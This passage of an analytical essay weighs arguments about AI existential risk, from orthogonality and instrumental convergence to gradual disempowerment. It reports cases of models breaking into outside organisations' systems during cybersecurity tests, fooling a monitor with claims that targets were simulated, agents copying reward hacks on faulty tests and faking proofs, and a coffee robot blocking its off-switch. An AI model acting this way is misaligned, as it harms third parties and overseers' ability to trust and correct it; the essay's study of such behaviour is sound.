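The last reason comes from *coherence arguments*. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. If it has an apple, it might pay you a penny to swap it for a pear, another to swap the pear for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three pence poorer, and you can repeat this until it has no money left. A system that noticed the problem would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Given some standard assumptions, an agent with fully consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a score.

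### Grace on weak agents

Utility maximisers are alarming because nearly anything might help them achieve their goals. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but both projects need energy, so they may still fight over it.

However, no real machine can be a perfect utility maximiser, because finding the best action in every situation would take an impossible amount of computation. Real systems are at most what Grace calls *pseudo-agents*, which tend to bring about some outcome but don't take every opportunity to do so. An ordinary thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent. At the other extreme, Grace imagines a thermostat that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. People are somewhere in between.

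A weak pseudo-agent could be very useful. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules like "if you are in the hallway, go north". It could tidy a house reliably but would never look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. She also doubts that customers would want the strongest agents. If a maximiser does terrible things when its goal is slightly wrong, milder versions of the same problem should annoy customers long before anyone is in danger. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

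The coherence arguments show only that an inconsistent system could gain by changing its preferences, and it might change them badly. In one of Grace's examples, a system prefers apples to bananas, considers bananas and oranges equally good, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but it gains nothing because its preferences are still circular.

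Grace now looks wrong to have suggested that demand might be mostly for systems like the chatbots and image generators of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. But she also described a world full of systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and that make plans and forecasts without any interest in rearranging the universe. Many current agents fit that description fairly well. Nobody has measured how much agency a catastrophe would require, so we can't say how close these agents are to that level.

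### Drexler's services

General ability may not require an agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that a large collection of separate AI services could do everything a general AI could, provided that one of them develops new services. Someone who needed something new would ask the development service to make a system for it. Each service would have a task of limited scope and duration, so no part of the collection would need a long-term aim.

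Drexler's best example is machine translation. An ideal translator would need to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, but its job would still be to turn one piece of text into another, so broad knowledge doesn't imply broad goals. Drexler accepts that the whole collection of services would tend to improve, acquire resources and preserve itself, because useful services attract money and useless ones disappear. He compares this to an economy or an ecosystem, where such tendencies arise without anyone planning them. He also thinks people could misuse the services, or use them to build dangerous agents.

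Drexler seems to be right that a general problem-solver needn't be a single agent with long-term goals. His proposal has done less well as a forecast, because each leading company mostly sells one general model for thousands of different jobs, and increasingly sells it as an agent. Each job is usually limited, as Drexler recommended, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will limit the methods it uses. In 2026, several models broke into other people's computers to finish an exercise.

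### Possible goals and likely goals

If the machines are agents, the usual argument that their goals would be harmful rests on two claims that Bostrom made famous. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine could, in principle, care only about counting grains of sand. ("Almost" rules out a few oddities, such as a genius whose only goal is to be stupid.)

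*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and that it can block the switch, but the time this takes creates a 1% chance of failure. The robot then succeeds 95% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 99% of the time if it blocks it. If its only goal is to fetch the coffee, it should block the switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

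But the same robot has no use for a second coffee machine or all the world's electricity. It would want those only if its goal were something like making as much coffee as possible forever. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources for better chess. So instrumental convergence gives nearly every agent some reason to resist interference, but it gives only agents with very ambitious or long-term goals a reason to take over the world. Drexler adds that the orthogonality thesis is useful to optimists too, because if a highly intelligent system can have any goal, it can have a modest one.

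The orthogonality thesis also can't tell us which goals are likely. A keyboard can produce any sequence of letters, but most of what comes out of keyboards is in some human language, because of who does the typing. Someone might object that most *possible* goals would be bad for us, just as most possible sequences of letters are gibberish. That would be worrying if developers chose goals at random, but they train their systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful. To conclude that a harmful goal is likely, we need a further premise, which is roughly this:

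> Training that makes a system useful will often give it final goals its developers did not intend, and some of these goals will be ambitious enough to bring it into serious conflict with people.

### What training would have to do

The main reason to expect conflicting goals is that developers can reward only what a system does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. If testers reward a system whenever they approve of its answers, its goal might become helping them, or it might become getting their approval. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as the testers can spot a bad one, but they conflict once the system can fool the testers.

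Human evolution gives some reason to think that a general problem-solver's goals could conflict with ours. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it didn't make leaving descendants their goal. They came to want sex, sweet food and the company of children, and once they understood how reproduction works, they invented contraception. However, the mismatch is only partial, since most people still have children and love them. AI developers can also describe what they want, test for bad behaviour and retrain the system before anyone uses it, which natural selection couldn't do.

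Grace has several doubts about the premise. People already disagree about values, and most of us don't think it's a catastrophe when someone with slightly different values has influence. So a machine's goals only have to be close enough to ours, and nobody knows how close that is.

Grace also thinks machines may get quite close to human values. Yudkowsky has argued that these values are fragile, because leaving out even one, such as our dislike of boredom, might result in a future that repeats the same perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that you could call human faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet an AI system that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. If machines learn our values as well as they have learned our faces, she thinks they might act on them better than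 we do.

This is a good reply to the worry that developers will forget to write down something important, but a less convincing reply to the example of the testers. We can't check a system's goals directly, as we can check whether a picture of a face has a nose, and a system that wanted only approval would give the same answers as a sincere one whenever anyone was checking. Knowing what people value is also different from wanting it, as Soares has said. Grace accepts that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share our goals. In that case its real goals could be almost anything.

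### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Some philosophers think the argument goes wrong before anyone gets to training. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it roughly like this:

> Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
> Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
> Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

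They think both premises are true if interpreted charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence like ours, only greater, as in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding means to a given goal without assessing the goal. If the meaning does change, the argument is invalid, like the argument that banks lend money, rivers have banks, and therefore rivers have something that lends money.

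The argument might be repaired by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, so Müller and Cannon try both meanings. If the word always means general intelligence, the second premise looks false. Humans have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that it was a waste of a life. A machine that greatly exceeded our abilities should be able to do the same.

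Now suppose that "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence. Programs like AlphaGo already have superhuman instrumental intelligence at Go, but they threaten nobody, because they consider only moves on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it could also win by bribing its opponent, or that it would lose if someone turned it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, and a general, who may decide that losing this battle is the way to win the war. They think that a machine able to widen its view this much has general intelligence. If it can consider bribery but can't consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go, they say, the "line seems to be arbitrary".

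Müller and Cannon consider two replies. A defender of the argument could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting. But then people who warn of existential risk could mean only that extinction is bad by their own standards. The defender could instead say that a machine might realise its goal was wrong and still have no motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon think this is possible but needs its own argument, and that a defender who had one would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They think badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they don't claim to have shown that AI is safe. They also say they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

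### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is all the argument needs. He starts from the four ways Müller and Cannon list in which a very intelligent machine might keep a terrible goal:

- It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition can do any kind of thinking that we can.
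- It can reflect on its goals but doesn't. He thinks it would certainly think about its instrumental goals, and leaves open how often it would think about its final one.
- It reflects on its final goal but doesn't revise it. He thinks this is what would normally happen.
- It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one. He rejects this too, because by an AI's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve.

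To explain the third case, he imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It would make fewer paperclips if it switched, so it decides to keep its goal.

A paperclip maximiser would change its goal if that produced more paperclips. Suppose that an even more powerful AI captures it and demands that it adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser will then rewrite its goal, because agreeing produces more paperclips than refusing.

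Häggström also disputes the claim that the Go-playing machine can't have certain thoughts. He says it can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. It would reject the claim about the moon because it is too intelligent to believe something false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would also reject the claim that killing everyone is bad in itself, since that would be false too. He thinks that humans revise their goals so often partly because they don't know what they want, and that this is no sign of superior intelligence. He compares the machine to a heroin addict who robs his own mother to buy the next dose.

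### Whether morality would motivate a machine

This answer assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover that killing everyone is wrong, just as it might discover a new theorem.

Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not stop a superintelligence from pursuing a harmful goal. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to find out the moral truth, and knowing it would have to make the agent act on it. He calls these three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute all three. The third is especially doubtful because people often seem to do things they know are wrong, though some philosophers reply that they don't really know it. Häggström also admits that his argument is partly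 circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a fixed final goal like making paperclips, which it couldn't if the Tall Order is true.

Even a machine that always did the right thing might not be good for us. If the right thing is to create as much pleasure as possible, it might replace people with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon also mention arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, but don't defend that view.

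Häggström concludes that the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the probability of catastrophe but doesn't reduce it to zero, so the risk remains. That is correct but shows very little, since hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero. (He says elsewhere in the same paper that he doesn't mean a tiny risk.)

### Better means and better ends

The charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" mostly fails, because the two thoughts that Müller and Cannon want to put together differ in a principled way. A machine that considers bribery is looking at more options but still judging them by how likely they are to win the game, whereas asking whether the game is worth winning requires another way to judge. A machine could become extremely good at finding options without acquiring one. Similarly, a general may realise that losing a battle will help to win the war without having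 any doubts about the war itself.

The human evidence also gives Müller and Cannon less support than they need. It shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but the orthogonality thesis is only that it need not end up with particular ones. Intelligent people have thought hard about eating meat and having children and reached opposite conclusions, and some have reasoned their way into murderous political movements.

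But Müller and Cannon have a point against Häggström's picture of the machine. The paperclip maximiser can protect its final goal because it has exactly one and knows what it is. People don't seem to have a goal like that, and systems that learn from human writing may not either. If a machine had many conflicting inclinations, reflection could change what it did, and we couldn't predict how from the argument about paperclips. It might become kinder, or settle on something its developers would hate. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a similar suggestion, that reflection might lead machines to one of several stable goals, depending on where they start.

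Müller and Cannon's version of the argument lacks the premise about training. Even if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, it follows only that a superintelligence *could* have a harmful goal. We can't determine how often training produces such goals through philosophical analysis alone, so it makes sense to look at how trained systems behave.

### The test incidents of 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic published a much longer assessment in September, after finding a fourth incident and scanning about 481 million transcripts for others of similar severity. All four happened during exercises in which a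 model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a piece of secret text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

| Model | What it said about the outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
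| Internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet | Broke into unrelated machines and cloud accounts, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded users' records and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Took control of a machine and read someone's personal information, after trying and failing to abandon the task |

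In July, Anthropic said these were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were simulated. In September it changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies rated 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written that the systems were probably real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model now wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead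 in about 45% of them, as before. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route.

Instructions also worked, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder to stay within the task, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 was more sensitive to whether access was permitted. It interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in none when a note said that access was prohibited.

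Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, which we would not expect from a model determined to gain access to other people's computers. Some of the evidence is less reassuring. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as private, and 13% of the time otherwise. Its stated belief that everything was simulated also misled one of the AI monitors Anthropic tested on the transcript. That monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, partly by reading their reasoning, which it says may be incomplete, though it has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

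These incidents are good evidence that the models acted against what almost everyone involved wanted, but poor evidence that they had lasting goals. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account, which it needed to publish the package. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and Drexler's limits on the duration of tasks would not have prevented it, because the task would have been over within two days. But a takeover would require a system, or many copies of one, to keep pursuing the same outcome from one task to the next, and Anthropic found nothing like that.

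The most direct evidence about training comes from Anthropic's simplified simulation of the OpenAI case, in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked. None of the eight ordinary Claude models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This supports the first half of the premise about training, since rewarding one kind of bad behaviour apparently produced another, more serious kind. The evidence also suggests that better training helps. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. All of these models claimed at the time that at least part of the situation was fake. This time they were right, so the figures may overstate what they would do in reality.

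Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. The September assessment doesn't cover this case.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A machine might also pick up bad behaviour from other machines. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests that checked their work was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could either submit a correct program and fail the test, or report the problem.

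Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheating, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. When agents saw one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two.

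Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests a different explanation for the spread of bad behaviour in the OpenAI incident. Agents were unlikely to find the message board that others were using unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that copied bad ideas may already have been inclined to cheat. This can't explain Vaid's main result, because Vaid chose which agents would see a cheat in those experiments.

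It seems more likely that these agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, or as a demonstration of how to pass, than that they have a goal of cheating. Vaid found that a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when working alone. The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So general ability doesn't make this behaviour inevitable, though one faulty test in a programming problem is a narrow basis for judging a model's character.

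The results are a problem for plans that rely on AI systems to check one another. Drexler argued that collusion would be easy to prevent if the systems were diverse and saw little of each other's work. Vaid's results don't refute him, because the teams consisted mostly of copies of one model and shared a record of everyone's submissions. But a company might well set up its agents that way because it is convenient.

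A lasting goal would have to persist after a conversation ends, and the cheating mostly did not. When the same agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

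Better memory might change this. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that redefined the symbols in unproven conjectures to make the conjectures pass as proved. It saved the trick in its memory for future runs, and other agents found the fraudulent proofs in a shared library. A model that learned continuously, as Hassabis wants future models to do, could also keep its bad habits.

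## Whether loss of control would be an existential catastrophe

A model that kept its bad habits could do a lot of damage without coming anywhere near ending humanity. Claude Mythos 5's malicious software package reached 15 outside systems, and the rest of the world carried on as usual. For an accident like that to become an existential catastrophe, at least three more things would have to be true:

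- The harm reaches more or less everyone in the world.
- Every attempt to stop it fails or comes too late.
- Humanity never recovers.

Neither general ability nor bad goals would guarantee that the harm from an AI spreads widely, goes unstopped, or is permanent. How far it spreads depends partly on what people have connected the AI to, whether anyone stops it depends on who is watching, and recovery depends on who and what is left. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that each step needs its own argument. They also count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome short of extinction, in which people may be alive and even prosperous but have lost any real influence over the future.

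### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how an AI could deliberately kill every human. The team thought that setting off all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and spread out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles.

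The team could not rule out two threats. One was a combination of engineered diseases, though something would still have to kill the communities that isolated themselves. The other was secret production of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer thinks that in either case the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep going after the society that supported it had collapsed.

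The requirement that an AI aim at extinction seems too strict. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, often by taking over their habitat. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* also objects that an AI that had permanently taken control could take billions of years to carry out its plans. In that case, how many people survive the first disaster matters less than whether they could ever regain control. Human tyrannies often weaken when the tyrant dies or his guards change sides, but an AI need not die and might not need human guards.

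### The checkpoints argument

Many people's first reaction is that somebody would notice and turn the machine off. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues develop this into an argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, but think people would have many chances to intervene before it could exterminate anyone.

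Richards and colleagues start by rejecting comparisons like the one with gorillas. They argue that more intelligent species don't "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones, and that sometimes the reverse has happened. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. When one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. Richards and colleagues think none of these applies to current AI. AI doesn't compete with us for electricity and chips, they argue, because we supply both. They conclude that a superintelligence would want to keep us alive, much as we need the plants that produce our oxygen.

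Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so Richards and colleagues expect an economy that could run without people to take a long time to build, with a checkpoint at each major step. Any plan to give an AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint.

The Devonian example shows that a species doesn't need intelligence to cause extinctions, but Soares and Ngo can accept that. The example also isn't very comforting, since the plants caused extinctions without hunting anything. People need plants for oxygen and have still cut down many forests. A machine that depended on human workers would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but humanity could still be permanently disempowered.

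Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the argument more formally. Slightly simplified, it is this:

A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People have an opportunity to intervene at each one, so they can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Their checkpoints are building the superintelligence at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off. Steven Pinker relies on the earliest of these when he says that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, relied on the last in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was warning of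 existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.)

Swoboda and colleagues think that every checkpoint after the decision to build a superintelligence comes too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks without being given access, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. To prevent this, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and all agree not to build it. But new abilities have often surprised developers, who don't fully understand how their models work, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

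Swoboda and colleagues seem to dismiss the later checkpoints too quickly, since the first machines to surpass people might still need human workers, and people could catch some of them making mistakes. But noticing is harder than Schmidt's question suggests. Anthropic, for example, found the fourth of its 2026 break-ins only after it had publicly described the first three.

Having many checkpoints also helps less if the same pressure makes people fail at all of them. Suppose there are five, and people have a one in five chance of failing at each. If the failures are independent, the chance of failing at all five is about one in 3,000. If a race between companies or countries causes every failure, the chance could be as high as one in five. And even if the argument is sound and people can prevent the catastrophe, they may still fail to do so.

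### Gradual disempowerment

Schmidt's question assumes that there would be something alarming to notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control for good without any sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plot by the machines. They make six claims, which are roughly these:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
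2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse, as when a company uses its profits to influence lawmakers.
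6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to feed themselves.

The argument depends mainly on the second claim. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, who spend much of it on things they want, so companies make those things. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a vicious ideology has needed living followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If machines did the work, generated the tax revenue, replaced the soldiers and spread the ideas, all these protections would weaken together.

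Several of the earlier premises aren't needed here. The machines only have to be good enough and cheap enough to replace people at almost everything, not far better than them. People hand over power one decision at a time, so the machines don't have to seize it. They also don't need goals of their own, because each could do exactly what its owner asked.

This version of the argument still depends on generality, perhaps more than any other. When machines took over weaving, weavers and their children could learn other jobs, so versatility has protected people against automation. It no longer will if machines can learn the new jobs too. A large collection of specialised systems like Drexler's would have the same effect. This protection might start to weaken before machines can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants,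 and that these teams' work may already reflect human values less well.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as changes in one part of society reinforce changes in the others. But people form movements, vote governments out and fight over new technology, often because of what they expect it to do. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives, and that this conflict could reverse the trend or change its direction.

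Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose to competitors who don't. This is plausible for a single company but less clear for a large country, and if the major powers agreed on limits, few competitors would remain. But Jedlička shows only that the future is less predictable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A conflict could end with people back in charge, or with a government using machines to put down the last effective revolt.

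The claim that the loss would be permanent has the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil money, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. Yet Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one, so good institutions can apparently survive a government's financial independence from its citizens, although Norway does still need Norwegians to do most of its work. Kulveit and colleagues also think that people can still intervene, for example by taxing AI revenue or requiring human oversight of important decisions, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

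It is also unclear how much influence people need. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than ever but no longer influence what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. If so, a comfortable life among machines that nobody directs might not be a catastrophe, though the arrangement would be fragile if people had no way to change it.

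### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Nielsen's argument doesn't depend on a slow handover of power either. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. Nobody knows of one yet, but if one is possible, machines that greatly speed up science may find it, and then somebody may use it.

Some people would want to cause an existential catastrophe. In the 1990s, the leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were trying to bring about the apocalypse, and the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, partly because it carried them out badly. Nielsen fears that AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

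Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but he doesn't expect this to last, because armies and idealists will want models without the restrictions. A group including the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that removing the safeguards from one freely available model cost a few hundred dollars. He also thinks that much work on alignment makes things worse, because well-behaved models sell better and so speed up the race. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an aligned machine, which faithfully pursues its users' goals, will pursue malicious ones too, and that whoever controlled a sufficiently powerful one could dominate everyone else.

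This argument does not require the machines to have goals that conflict with ours or to hold power over anyone. Nielsen assumes superintelligence, but a dangerous discovery might not require even general intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2022 case in which researchers showed that a system built to design medicines could easily propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Generality matters more for a user with no expertise, who would need help with every stage of making a weapon, not just the design.

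Nielsen takes most seriously the reply that societies deal with dangers as they appear. They saved the ozone layer, and they could restrict laboratory equipment and use AI for defence. He agrees that this will work for a while, but defence can be far more expensive than attack. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, yet in 2014 fire cost the United States about $328 billion, of which $273 billion went on protection. In a postscript criticising his own essay, he imagines people in 5000 BCE learning that individuals would one day have a thousand times their destructive power. They would probably have expected ruin, but law and government improved as that power grew.

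The disagreement is mostly about whether a recipe for ruin exists, and Nielsen admits that he can't prove that one does. His definition also includes catastrophes that may not be existential. If 90% of people died, about 800 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in the middle of the eighteenth century. That would be the worst event in human history, but it would be existential only if the survivors couldn't rebuild.

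### Smart enough to go extinct?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, uses human intelligence as evidence of danger, whereas most arguments about AI use it as evidence of what machines could do. He argues that general intelligence may be bad for the survival of any species that has it. He attributes the danger to the ability itself rather than to bad goals, so he thinks even a well-aligned machine would be dangerous. On his argument, machines would have to be general to pose this danger, but they wouldn't have to be far more intelligent than humans, because ordinary human intelligence was enough to invent nuclear weapons.

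Klotz measures success by how long a lineage lasts, because measures like technology favour humans from the start. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years and cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, around three billion, though neither has anything like general intelligence. Mass extinctions don't seem to have spared clever animals. The one that killed all dinosaurs except birds favoured small creatures that could eat many things and shelter underground or in water.

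Klotz is most troubled by what he calls the *existential risk paradox*, which is that general intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming but only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks this danger may be a predictable result of general intelligence, since the reasoning that produces medicines can also produce plagues. More speculatively, he suggests that it might explain why we see no sign of aliens, though they may never have evolved.

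The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because *Homo sapiens* is a single species and horseshoe crabs are a whole lineage. The first horseshoe crabs were different species from those alive today, and our own ancestors lived in the sea at about the same time. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, so ours is young, but its youth doesn't show that it will be short-lived. Klotz also chose lineages that survived. More than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and almost none of them had general intelligence.

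Klotz acknowledges this survivorship bias, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long and no generally intelligent one has. We would expect that whether or not intelligence is dangerous, because the only generally intelligent lineage we can observe is too new to have lasted that long.

The mass extinctions can't show whether general intelligence helps a species survive, since no species had it at the time. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. This is more direct evidence about brains, but slow breeding poses little threat to a species with eight billion members.

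The paradox is also not quite as unique as he claims. Biologists call it *evolutionary suicide* when natural selection favours individuals in a way that drives their species to extinction, and *Approaches to Macroevolution* cites several reviews of possible examples. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes how it could happen to soil microbes. The microbes release enzymes that turn soil into food for all of them. A mutant that makes less enzyme has more energy to grow, so it spreads, and the next mutant makes even less. In a large, isolated population, this continues until there is too little food and all the microbes die.

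However, this happens in a mathematical model, and *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that researchers have rarely studied evolutionary suicide in real populations. Klotz could still be right that no other species has found several quick ways to destroy itself worldwide.

A more serious problem is that Klotz has a sample of one species, and we don't know what will happen to it. As far as anyone knows, no generally intelligent species has ever destroyed itself. Our survival so far doesn't show that general intelligence is safe either, because of the same selection effect that weakens the argument from evolution. Neanderthals, who had brains about as big as ours and died out around 40,000 years ago, might be a second case, but there is no sign that they destroyed themselves. If our ancestors helped cause their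 extinction, it supports the gorilla argument more than Klotz's.

A single case can still show how a danger arises. People used physics to build nuclear weapons, and we can see without fossil evidence that cleverer machines might discover something worse. But this is essentially Nielsen's argument, and the example of horseshoe crabs adds little to it.

Another gap in the argument is that the paradox concerns a trait that endangers its owner. Applied directly to AI, it would imply that machines threaten machines rather than us. Klotz answers that any general problem-solver acting in the world can change it in ways it can't predict, and we would be living in the same world. Whether this applies to a well-aligned machine depends on whether its foresight improves as quickly as its power, which we can't learn from the history of life.

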